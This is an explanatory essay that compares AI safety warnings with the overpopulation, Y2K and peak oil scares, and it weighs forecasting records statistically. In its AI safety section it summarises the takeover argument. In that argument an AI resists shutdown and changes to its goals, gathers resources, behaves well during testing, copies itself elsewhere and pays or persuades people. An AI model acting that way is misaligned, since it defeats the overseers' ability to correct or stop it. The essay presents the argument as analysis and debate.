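# How AI safety compares with the peak oil, Y2K and overpopulation movements

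## What were the peak oil, Y2K and overpopulation movements, and what is the AI safety movement?

Between the late 1960s and about 2011, many educated people, most visibly in the United States, expected a catastrophe from overpopulation, Y2K or peak oil. Those who feared overpopulation thought that population growth would soon cause mass famine. Those who feared Y2K (the year 2000) thought that computers would fail at the turn of the century and bring down power, banking and transport. Those who feared peak oil thought that world oil production was about to shrink and that industrial society would shrink or collapse as a result. None of these catastrophes happened on the scale that the most vocal believers predicted. Since about 2000, a fourth group, the AI safety movement, has warned that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. Its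 critics often reply that people have heard similar warnings before.

A secular technical doomsday movement is a group of people who expect social collapse or mass death within their lifetimes on scientific or engineering grounds rather than religious ones. Scholars of religion use a related term, "technological millenarianism". CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, Susannah Crockford's entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, covers beliefs that technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race, and places the Y2K scare and fear of superintelligent machines in the same history. This term is broader because it includes optimists who look forward to merging with computers.

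The word "expect" makes the definition hard to apply. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of causing human extinction does not expect extinction, just as a person who buys fire insurance does not expect a fire. Most of the programmers who repaired date code in the 1990s expected to finish the job. Many people in all four movements reject the doomsday label for this reason, and on a strict reading of "expect", a good number of them are right.

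### Overpopulation

Thomas Malthus, a British clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that population grows by multiplication while the food supply grows only by addition, so population must eventually outgrow the food supply. Worry about overpopulation returned strongly after the Second World War, when better public health cut death rates in poor countries. World population growth peaked at about 2.1 percent a year between 1965 and 1970, according to the historian Derek Hoff's encyclopedia entry *Zero Population Growth*. At that rate, the population doubles in 33 years.

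Paul Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist at Stanford University, became the face of the movement. The head of the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, asked him to write a book quickly, and Ehrlich and his wife Anne drafted *The Population Bomb* in about three weeks. It came out in May 1968 under his name alone. In its opening, Ehrlich announced that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. Smithsonian's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* recounts that no major newspaper reviewed it for four months. In February 1970 Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show*, which had tens of millions of viewers. He was funny, and sales rose sharply. A historian writing in The Conversation puts them at more than 2 million copies, and Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* (2026) puts them at 3 million.

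Ehrlich also co-founded a membership organisation, Zero Population Growth (ZPG), in 1968. It lobbied, published newsletters and urged couples to stop at two children. By 1971 it had 35,000 members in more than 400 chapters, according to *Malthus at the Movies* (Olszynko-Gryn and Ellis, 2018). Decades later, Ehrlich told Retro Report, a maker of historical documentaries, that ZPG had 60,000 members and 600 chapters in those years. The historians' number is safer, since he was speaking from memory.

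The movement faded almost as fast as it had grown. American birth rates dropped in the early 1970s, President Nixon backed away from the subject, and by Hoff's account the movement had lost its momentum by the end of the decade. The idea had harsher effects abroad, where India carried out more than eight million sterilisations in the mid-1970s, many of them forced. Famines did strike in that decade, but they killed four to five million people, mostly because of war, and world population has since more than doubled while the share of people who are hungry has fallen from roughly one in four to one in ten, by the figures Smithsonian cites. Ehrlich regarded the improvement as a temporary reprieve. He died on March 13, 2026, aged 93 (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, 2026). ZPG is now called Population Connection. Its tribute to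 him, Nater's *Reflecting on Paul Ehrlich's legacy* (2026), defends his alarm about nature but calls the book "problematic" for suggesting that coercion might be necessary.

### Y2K

The Y2K fault was a matter of two missing digits. Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s and 1970s, so programmers stored years in short form, 1955 as 55. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant who became the best-known voice on the problem, used his own age to explain it. de Jager (1997), in *You've got to be Kidding!*, points out that a computer asked for his age in 1996 subtracts his birth year from the current one:

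96 − 55 = 41

That is correct. In the year 2000 the same program performs the same subtraction:

00 − 55 = −55

A person cannot be minus 55 years old. Computers used the same arithmetic to calculate interest on loans, to track when credit cards and drugs expired and which invoices were overdue, and to schedule maintenance. It was hard to predict what a given machine would do with an impossible result. It might keep running, store the wrong number and corrupt its records, or stop. The historian Zachary Loeb regards this unpredictability as the central problem (Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*).

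Any programmer could correct a faulty line, but the faulty lines were hard to find. A large company might own 100 million lines of code, and de Jager estimated that a person who spent one second on each would need 13 years of working days to look through them. Dates also had no standard label, and one programmer had called his "Snowball". According to an account of the repairs in The Conversation, engineers expanded the year to four digits where there was room. Elsewhere they programmed the software to read 00 to 50 as the 2000s and 51 to 99 as the 1900s, and they replaced the hardware where the fault was in a chip. The larger fear was that a failed power grid or telephone network would bring down systems that had no date fault of their own.

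Robert Bemer, a computer scientist, published a warning as early as 1971, but few people listened until the mid-1990s, after de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000". John Koskinen, who ran the US government's preparations, put the worldwide cost of preparing at $200 billion, half of it American (Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999)). Other estimates run to $300 billion. When the date came, it brought late Medicare payments, a degraded spy satellite, some trouble with emergency telephone lines, and little else. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, described most of the American failures as "minor, localized, and short-lived".

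Y2K may not have been a movement at all. Nobody joined it as people joined Zero Population Growth, and most of those involved were employees working to a deadline. The people who expected society to break down looked more like a movement, but there were few of them. Two weeks before the new year, Gallup (1999) found that 1 percent of Americans expected an economic breakdown, down from 4 percent a year earlier. Yet 42 percent said, when the pollster read them a list of precautions, that they had stockpiled food and water or would do so, so stockpiling was evidently a poor sign that someone expected a breakdown.

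### Peak oil

Peak oil is the moment when the world's rate of oil production, in barrels per day, reaches its maximum, after which it declines. Perhaps half of the recoverable oil is still in the ground at that point. The movement feared the years after the peak, when an economy built on the assumption of more oil would have less each year.

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made the idea of peak oil credible by forecasting in 1956 that American production would peak by about 1970, which it did that year. In the late 1990s two retired oil geologists, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, applied similar reasoning to the whole world. In 2005 Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker, questioned whether Saudi Arabia had as much oil as it claimed. Writers such as Richard Heinberg and James Howard Kunstler told the general public that without cheap diesel for tractors and trucks, supermarkets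 could not stay full, and so suburbs could not survive.

The American peak oil movement flourished from about 2005 to 2011. According to *National Decline as the End of the World* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2013), a historian's study of the movement, more than 200,000 Americans came to believe between 2005 and 2010 that scarcity would soon bring down industrial society. They had no counterpart to the group Zero Population Growth (ZPG) and mostly did not lobby. They shared their ideas through books, blogs, podcasts and online forums, and prepared in private. The price of oil rose above $140 a barrel in July 2008 and a deep recession followed, which many of them took for the start of the collapse.

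American companies then learned to extract oil from shale by fracturing the rock. US production began rising around 2009 and by 2018 had passed its 1970 record. The Oil Drum, the site where the movement's more technical members argued over the data, stopped publishing in 2013.

### AI safety

The idea behind the AI safety movement predates it. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each generation building a cleverer one. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence by 2030 at the latest. According to CDAMM, most of these early figures welcomed the prospect.

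Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded an institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine would be lethal unless somebody first worked out how to give it safe goals. His essays gathered a following online, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the argument in academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). For some years, only a small circle of philosophers, programmers and donors worried about the problem.

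That changed as the technology advanced. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google and began to warn publicly of the danger. That May, hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These three are frontier laboratories, companies that build the most capable models. The movement now includes researchers at such laboratories, academics, government officials, funders, and campaigners such as PauseAI, which wants a halt to the training of more powerful systems. It has no membership roll, but probably little more than a thousand people worked on the problem full time in 2025. By headcount it is far smaller than ZPG was, though it is much closer to the industry it worries about.

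The argument that a machine could escape human control begins with how companies make AI models. Developers build a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure repeatedly nudges those numbers toward outputs that score well, so nobody writes the model's aims into it line by line. When the finished model does well on tests, it is difficult to tell from its behavior whether it pursues what its developers intended or something else that happened to earn the same scores, and nobody can yet read the answer reliably from the numbers. Making a model pursue what its developers intended is the problem of alignment.

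The next step in the argument is that a system with almost any long-range goal has reason to avoid being switched off, to keep others from changing the goal, and to acquire money, computers and energy, because all of these help it achieve the goal. Bostrom's example is a machine given the task of making paperclips, which ends up turning every available resource into paperclips. That includes people, because they are in the way and made of usable material, not because the machine hates them.

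With a weak system none of this matters much, because an engineer who notices the fault can stop the program and fix it. A superintelligence could anticipate this. It might behave well during testing, copy itself to other machines, and persuade or pay people to do what it could not do itself. A chess beginner playing a grandmaster can predict that he will lose without knowing which move will beat him, and people who fear superintelligence think humanity would be in the same position. They add that the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again.

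Critics dispute different parts of this argument. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence depends on a body, a culture and an environment, each AI program handles one kind of task, and bottlenecks keep progress roughly linear. The claim about single tasks no longer holds, since one model can now write software, translate and prove theorems. The point about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss, but it concerns the speed of progress. The case for danger does not strictly require an explosion, though it does require machines that plan better than people and have aims that differ from what people intended. Speed still matters because slow progress would let engineers find and correct faults in weaker systems before a failure could be catastrophic. The danger therefore depends largely on whether the methods that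 make today's models mostly well behaved would keep working on models more intelligent than the people who make them, and informed people disagree widely about that.

### Moderates and extremists

Each of these movements included people who disagreed sharply with one another, and Y2K shows the split most clearly. Engineers, industry bodies and officials held that the fault was real and that they could fix it. Others expected serious failures. Ed Yourdon, a respected author on programming, wrote a bestseller about the coming failures and moved to a solar-powered house in New Mexico. Gary North, who ran one of the most popular Y2K websites, advised people to buy gold and grain, quit work and find a remote cabin, according to Time. Harris Miller, the president of a computer industry association, called such people "panic-mongers" in Deseret News' *Who was responsible for Y2K hype and panic*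 (2000). Both sides agreed that storing years as two digits was a problem, but they disagreed about whether the repairs would be done in time and how far the failures would spread.

De Jager is hard to place. He wrote that unrepaired computers would "go on strike" and that business would come to a halt, which sounds like North. But he followed this with a plan to appoint someone, count the code, find the critical systems and leave a full year for testing. North belonged to a Christian movement that wanted society under biblical law, so a comparison confined to secular movements can use his technical claims but has to be careful with his motives.

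The population movement was divided more over the remedy than the forecast. According to Hoff, most supporters wanted education, contraception and voluntary restraint, while a small, loud minority wanted compulsory sterilisation. Ehrlich, the movement's most famous leader, hoped that voluntary methods would suffice but favoured "compulsion if voluntary methods fail", which puts him at least partly in its extreme wing. He was also inconsistent about the doomsday label. He reminded readers of *The Population Bomb* that its scenarios were only possibilities, but two years later he told a television audience that the end would come within fifteen years. He afterwards called the scenarios the book's biggest tactical error. When members of a movement reject the label, their other statements are therefore worth checking.

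The moderates in the peak oil movement were geologists and energy analysts who debated when oil production would peak and how fast it would then decline. They expected an expensive, perhaps painful, change to other fuels. The extreme wing, the peakists, expected a near-term peak to cause social collapse. Schneider-Mayerson found that many peakists changed occupations or bought land, and some left their partners.

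The moderates in AI safety are mostly researchers and officials who test models, look for signs of deception and draft safety standards. They tend to think catastrophe is possible and worth a great deal of effort to prevent, but not the most likely outcome. Yudkowsky is at the other end. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. They want an international ban, and Yudkowsky has written that states should be willing to enforce one by bombing an illegal data centre. As with overpopulation, the most extreme forecast comes from a founder, so it can't be dismissed as a fringe view.

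A fair comparison has to keep these wings apart. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour is comparable to a programmer who checked payroll code in 1998, and Yudkowsky to someone who was nearly certain of collapse, such as Yourdon or Kunstler. Critics who compare North's cabin with Hinton's warnings are matching the worst of one movement with the most respectable of another. Defenders of AI safety make the same mistake when they compare their best researchers with the survivalists of 1999. It also helps to separate how dire a forecast is from how drastic the proposed remedy is. The extremists of Y2K and peak oil mostly withdrew and looked after themselves, whereas those of overpopulation and AI have wanted governments to compel other people.

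Several features bear on whether AI safety belongs with the other three movements. One is the forecast: whether it had a date, whether it was conditional, how certain the forecasters were, and what would have counted against it. Each forecast also has a driver, the measurable trend on which it rests (population growth, oil depletion, uncorrected date code or AI capability), and a last step, the inference from that trend to catastrophe. The driver can continue while the last step fails, as when population kept rising but the predicted great famine did not come. Other features are how much evidence people could see in advance, whether the warnings came from insiders in the industry concerned, how far governments and companies absorbed the movement's people and aims, and how its members behaved. The last is the reason each earlier catastrophe did not arrive, which matters because a false alarm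 and a successful repair look much the same afterwards.

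## Do earlier failed predictions show that warnings about AI are wrong?

Critics of the AI safety movement often argue that educated people have predicted many times that technology or industry would soon wreck civilisation, and civilisation is still here, so the present warning is probably wrong too. This is a reasonable place to start, because most people cannot judge for themselves whether an AI model might deceive its developers, but anyone can ask how similar warnings turned out.

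### The life cycle of an alarm

The most careful version of this argument is Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026. He asks why few people in the nineteenth century feared that industry would end the world, even though it was transforming daily life. Intellectuals discussed the "coal question", the worry that industry would collapse when coal ran out, but the public hardly noticed. Fear of the world ending became popular only after the First World War, when writers and politicians expected the next war to destroy civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament so in 1932. The Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, and civilisation survived. After 1945, in Landau-Taylor's account, people expected some technology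 to destroy the world within their lifetimes, but the expected cause kept changing: radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

He thinks each popular alarm goes through the same stages. Thinkers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound given their assumptions. For example, enough radioactive cobalt, spread evenly over the Earth, would kill everyone outside a shelter. Some of these thinkers then describe vividly how the disaster could happen within a decade or two, and these arguments are less rigorous. (Weather spreads fallout very unevenly, and nobody ever built a cobalt bomb.) The careful ones insist they are only offering a scenario, but journalists, activists and novelists drop the qualifications, so the public hears that civilisation will soon end.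 After twenty or thirty years of waiting, people lose interest, even though nobody has refuted the arguments.

Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is to jump from "possible in principle" to "soon", and he applies this criticism directly to AI. The idea that superhuman AI would be dangerous is old, since stories of machines replacing humanity go back at least to a Czech play of 1920. The AI safety movement added the claim that such machines are close, which he finds badly supported.

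James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, makes a blunter version of the argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including the population bomb and peak oil. Lewis assumes the warnings are false and mostly tries to explain why people believe them. He blames the memory of nuclear war, a loss of faith in democratic government, and an internet that rewards frightening stories. He may be right about all of these, but frightening stories attract an audience whether or not they are accurate, so his explanation doesn't help us tell a false alarm from a true one.

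In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) takes his cases from war and foreign policy. He recalls that Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. The Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. Alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and according to Mueller, AI is the threat they had left. He also complains that people who put the chance of doom at 10 percent can never be proved wrong.

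Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Yudkowsky to Ehrlich and predicts that he will prove just as wrong. It also points to the harm done by believing Ehrlich, whose ideas contributed to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. It repeats a good question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world has to go on not ending before a believer concludes that the reason for expecting it to end was wrong. The site collects old newspaper clippings about inventions that people feared. The endorsements it reprints include one from Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, who calls AI fear another "moral panic", and one from Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who mentions electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio.

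Landau-Taylor's version is the best of these because it adds a mechanism to the list of failed predictions. The mechanism would produce false alarms whatever the facts, which gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue. He still says that each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits.

His life cycle fits the three earlier movements only loosely. The population movement lost its momentum in about ten years and the peak oil movement in about six, well short of twenty or thirty. Concern about Y2K ended because the date arrived, not because people gradually lost interest. A more serious problem is that the cycle describes public attention, which fades from real dangers as well as imaginary ones. Most people stopped worrying about nuclear war after the Cold War ended, but the nuclear powers still own thousands of warheads.

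### True alarms and ignored dangers

Suppose a smoke detector goes off ten times in a year, nine times because of burnt toast and once because of a fire. Its owner would be foolish to throw it away. To know what an alarm is worth, she has to compare how often the detector sounds when there is a fire with how often it sounds when there isn't. On hearing it, she should multiply her odds that the house is on fire by this ratio:

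P(alarm | fire) ÷ P(alarm | no fire)

A warning of catastrophe is evidence of danger only to the extent that people give such warnings more often when the danger is real than when it isn't. A list of failed predictions helps estimate only the second rate, and even for that, critics of AI safety would also need to count the many inventions that never produced a doomsday movement. To estimate the first, they would need to count the warnings that came true and the dangers that people ignored. No full count seems to exist, and defenders of AI safety have made this their main reply.

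Warnings about real dangers are easy to find. Lewis himself considers nuclear war a real existential threat, and the only one technology has created so far. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, gave the same example to Canadian MPs, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He agreed that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong, but said that the danger from nuclear weapons turned out to be real and that governments treat them very differently from the internet. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares cite leaded petrol and Chernobyl as dangers that people played down. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of case studies, gives many examples of authorities ignoring even "loud and late" warnings.

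The closest thing to a proper count of false alarms comes from the regulation of health and environmental hazards. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, many of them from books by critics of regulation. They accepted only the four in which a government had acted against the suspected hazard and later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the hazard did not exist. One of the four, the American swine flu campaign of 1976, shows that acting on a false alarm can also kill people. It vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated.

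Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the same European agency, lists all 88 cases. It classes 28 as real risks, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, and 32 as undecided. Although the sample came largely from people looking for false alarms, real risks outnumbered false alarms by seven to one among the cases with a clear verdict.

That ratio probably makes people who raise alarms look more accurate than they are. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria could label even a non-existent risk "real", for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measured fact. The definition also excludes 11 alarms because no government acted on them, including the clearly false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Counting all 11 as false would make the tally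 28 real to 15 false. The alarms also concerned ordinary hazards, such as saccharin, so the count is better evidence against the idea that warnings are nearly always wrong than evidence about forecasts of collapse.

Critics and defenders also disagree about what counts as a failed warning. In *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist algon33 reviewed old warnings that are often mocked and found that many had partly come true. Coffee houses helped to bring about revolutions, books weakened the habit of memorising epic poems, and machines put textile workers out of work. Lewis, by contrast, writes that the fear of automation destroying jobs has proved wrong every time. They disagree because Lewis counts all jobs, while algon33 counts those of the textile workers. Lewis also contrasts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions with the 7 million who died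 of Covid-19. But 7 million is roughly the number of confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone, which makes a 2019 warning of a terrible pandemic much closer to right than wrong.

algon33 concedes that the old warnings exaggerated and that the benefits of books and looms outweighed the harm. That concession gives a critic of AI safety quite a lot. If warnings tend to be right about the direction of a change and wrong about its size, the natural forecast for AI is serious trouble well short of extinction. The essay is better as a correction to the jokes about coffee than as support for the larger claim.

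### How the choice of cases sets the answer

The set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to come true is its reference class. Some arithmetic shows how much depends on choosing it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its record alone, now called the rule of succession. If a kind of event has happened s times in n cases, the estimated chance that it happens in the next case is

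(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, every possible success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n cases with no success, a rate p deserves weight in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ, since that is the probability of n failures in a row. The average rate under those weights is

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Here a "success" is a forecast of catastrophe that came true. The table applies the rule to several sets of cases that someone might compare with AI.

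| Cases counted | Number | Came true | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpopulation, Y2K and peak oil | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Ten well-known predictions of collapse | 10 | 0 | about 8% |
| Two hundred scares about anything new | 200 | 0 | about 0.5% |
| Four alarms with expert support, judged by whether catastrophe struck | 4 | 0 | about 17% |
| The same four, judged by whether the danger was real | 4 | 3 | about 67% |

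The estimate falls by a factor of 40 when the list of failed warnings grows from three cases to two hundred, although AI itself has not changed. Anyone who wants a low estimate can lengthen the list with scares about bicycles and elevators. But few people, if any, thought that bicycles would kill everyone, and a scare about morals or nerves is weak evidence about forecasts of mass death.

The four expert-backed alarms come from a passage Will Petillo wrote for *Memetic Judo #1*, a guide to answering objections to AI safety. He counts only predictions that many relevant experts supported. He lists Malthus's population crisis as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that cooperation averted or reduced. He admits that he worked from memory, and four cases are very few. The list still shows that how predictions are scored matters as much as which ones are selected.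 The ozone layer did not collapse, which a critic can count as a failed prediction and a defender as a successful warning. If all three averted or reduced dangers are scored the same way, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next such warning is right at 17 percent on the critic's count and 67 percent on the defender's.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's comparison with a different one. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he describes a fellow blogger who dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion because it belonged with "beliefs in coming of a new world", which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson reached a different conclusion by comparing the arrival of advanced AI with the beginnings of farming and industry, which both happened and greatly sped up economic growth.

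Very few cases closely resemble AI, so an estimate based only on them would mostly reflect the starting assumption. With no cases at all, Laplace's rule gives 50 percent, which is an absurd starting point for a claim that everyone will die. A larger class makes the estimate depend less on that assumption, but only by including cases that have little in common with AI. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and they aren't. According to Landau-Taylor, Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb* and was also a chief organiser of the campaign about nuclear winter. Two failed predictions from the same person are weaker evidence about alarms in general than two from unconnected people.

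Mueller ridicules a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade, but Laplace's rule gives a similar figure, about 8 percent, for the chance that the next prediction comes true after ten failures and no successes (the middle of the table). Someone could fairly start from a more sceptical assumption than Laplace's and get a much lower figure, but that figure would then come partly from the assumption and only partly from the ten failures.

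### Forecasts that no survivor can confirm

The record of extinction predictions is hard to interpret because nobody would be here to count one that had come true. Survivors therefore find that every past prediction of extinction failed, however dangerous the past was. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the outcome determines who is left to observe it.

Imagine a thousand planets that each face ten dangers, with a 50 percent chance of extinction each time. About one planet survives, and its historians look back on ten false alarms in a row. If the chance were 1 percent each time, about 904 planets would survive, and their historians would have the same record. A historian therefore cannot tell from the record alone whether her planet faced a 50 percent risk each time or a 1 percent risk.

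The selection effect certainly weakens the inference from "we are still here" to "we were never in danger", but it may not destroy it. Survivors of the safe planets outnumber survivors of the dangerous ones by about 904 to 1. If a historian may regard herself as a random draw from all the survivors, she should think that her planet was probably safe, and her record is some evidence of that. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether she may reason this way, and the question remains unsettled.

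The three earlier movements cannot excuse their failed predictions by arguing that nobody would have survived to see them come true. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes Ehrlich's prediction that famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The world had about three and a half billion people when he wrote that, and if he had been right, some three billion of them would have lived to confirm it. A collapse after Y2K or peak oil would also have left a great many witnesses. Because people would have seen these forecasts come true, their failure counts fully against the people who made them and the habits of thought that produced them.

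A failed forecast of extinction can sometimes count as evidence, even though nobody would survive to see it come true, if people can check the steps that were meant to lead there. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology, the engineering of machines on the scale of molecules, would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". By 2010 no laboratory was anywhere near building such machines, so his timing was wrong, and neither luck nor the fact that only survivors can check the forecast explains the error. It is a fair mark against his judgement of how fast a technology will arrive. But the reviewer notes that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and "a serial doom-monger", and still be right this time.

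### From "possible" to "soon"

Landau-Taylor's point about the leap to "soon" holds up even without a count of past predictions. Coal and oil are finite, and no population can grow forever on one planet. The people who warned of these limits in 1865, 1968 and 2005 were right that they exist, but wrong to conclude that disaster would come within a few years. A reader who hears that AI could kill everyone within ten years therefore has good reason to treat the timing as a separate claim that needs its own argument.

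Even the modest lesson that we should distrust predictions about timing does not fit Y2K, because the calendar fixed the date. People who expected society to collapse, such as Gary North, were wrong about the repairs, so a critic who had learned to doubt only the timing of predictions would have had no reason to doubt theirs.

AI researchers have often predicted faster progress than they achieved. Landau-Taylor notes that specialists have more than once thought they were close to a machine with general intelligence, only for progress to stall in an AI winter. But predictions of slow progress have a poor record too, as Chollet's 2017 claim about single-task programs shows. Landau-Taylor's statement that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation is also a claim about timing, and he gives no measurement to support it.

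Both sides agree that technology's power to destroy keeps growing. *Memetic Judo #1* uses a term from Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur and campaigner, who calls the most harm a technology can do, on purpose or by accident, its "blast radius". The largest blast radius has grown from the sword to gunpowder to the nuclear arsenal, so by the critics' own method of extending past trends, some invention should eventually reach everybody. Landau-Taylor accepts the trend and correctly adds that it doesn't show whether to expect the disaster in five years, fifty or five hundred. The history of famine forecasts doesn't show this either, because whether hundreds of millions starved in the 1970s depended on harvests, birth rates and trade, while the arrival of superintelligence depends on computing power and research.

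## How were the forecasts made, and what could prove them wrong?

Ehrlich's forecast of famine was easy to criticize because he named a decade and a death toll and expressed almost no doubt. He also wrote, in a passage that Reason reprints, that nothing could now prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate", a prediction that anyone could check against official statistics. The rate fell from 12 deaths per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 per 1,000 in 2023.

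He judged that farmers in poor countries could not raise their harvests as fast as the population was growing. The population growth rate had been measured, but his claim about farmers was a guess, and the forecast failed because that guess was wrong.

In 1980 Ehrlich accepted a sharper test, a bet with the economist Julian Simon, who thought that resources would become cheaper as people found more of them. They bet on the price of $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, which Ehrlich had picked. If the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. The metals lost more than half their value, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. Metal prices swing with the business cycle, so another decade might have gone the other way, and the bet was about scarcity rather than famine. But it's a good model of how two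 people who disagree about the distant future can agree on a nearer test that could prove either of them wrong.

### World3

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered scenarios instead of a dated prediction. They came from World3, a computer model that simulates population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, pollution and remaining non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

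Two feedback loops in the model drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more goods, some of which go into building further factories. Other loops limit growth. As the richest ores run out, mining takes a larger share of capital and leaves less for replacing worn-out machines. Once machines wear out faster than industry replaces them, output falls, farms lose fertiliser and fuel, and hunger raises the death rate. Pollution also cuts harvests and shortens lives, but only after a delay. Because of such delays, population and industry keep growing after what supports them has begun to fail, so they overshoot and collapse instead of levelling off.

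In the standard run, which assumed no major change in how people behaved, the collapse came in the twenty-first century. When the team doubled the stock of resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. A formula in the book shows why extra resources help so little. If reserves would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows by a fraction r each year, they really last

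T = ln(1 + rs) ÷ r

Known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grew by 2.6 percent a year, they would have lasted 95 years, and reserves five times as large would have lasted only 154.

The team said that the runs showed tendencies and were not predictions for particular years. Landau-Taylor complains in Palladium that careful people who speak only of scenarios are never publicly proved wrong. That is partly fair here, because the forecast applied only if the world kept growing as it already was. But the book expected growth to hit the limits in about a hundred years, so the forecast would be refuted if the world kept growing in the same way until 2072 without trouble. Data from the early decades are a much weaker test, because a run that ends in collapse looks much like one that doesn't while both are still rising.

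### Hubbert's curve

Peakists had something that the other movements lacked, a famous forecast that had come true. In 1956 Hubbert drew possible curves of American oil production by hand, making the area under each equal to the total amount of recoverable oil. He later expressed the idea as an equation, the logistic:

P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

P is production per year, Q is all the oil produced so far, U is the recoverable total and k is a growth rate. Early on, Q is tiny compared with U, the bracket is close to 1, and production grows by a fraction k each year. As the oil runs down, the bracket shrinks towards zero. Production is highest when Q = U/2, with half the oil still in the ground. Solving the equation gives the number of years until the peak:

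t = ln(U/Q − 1) ÷ k

The United States had produced about 52 billion barrels of oil by 1956, and Hubbert used 150 and 200 billion as his low and high estimates of U. With k = 0.07, the formula puts the peak in 1965 for the low estimate and 1971 for the high one, both within a year of the dates he read off his drawings. Production peaked in 1970, so his high estimate gave the right date, but production was about 17 percent higher than his upper curve.

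Now suppose that geologists had missed half the oil. Doubling U delays the peak by about

ln 2 ÷ k = 0.69 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 10 years

The approximation holds while little of the oil has been extracted. (For the low American estimate in 1956, when a third had been extracted, the delay would have been 13 years.) This result explains much of the peakists' confidence. If an optimist announced enormous new fields, a peakist could answer that they would delay the peak by only a decade.

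The answer is right only if the growth rate, k, stays constant, and it didn't. World oil production grew by about 7 percent a year until 1973, when high prices led people to use less, and by 1 or 2 percent a year after that. Hubbert had expected world production to peak around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year. In 2000 it was about twice that and still rising.

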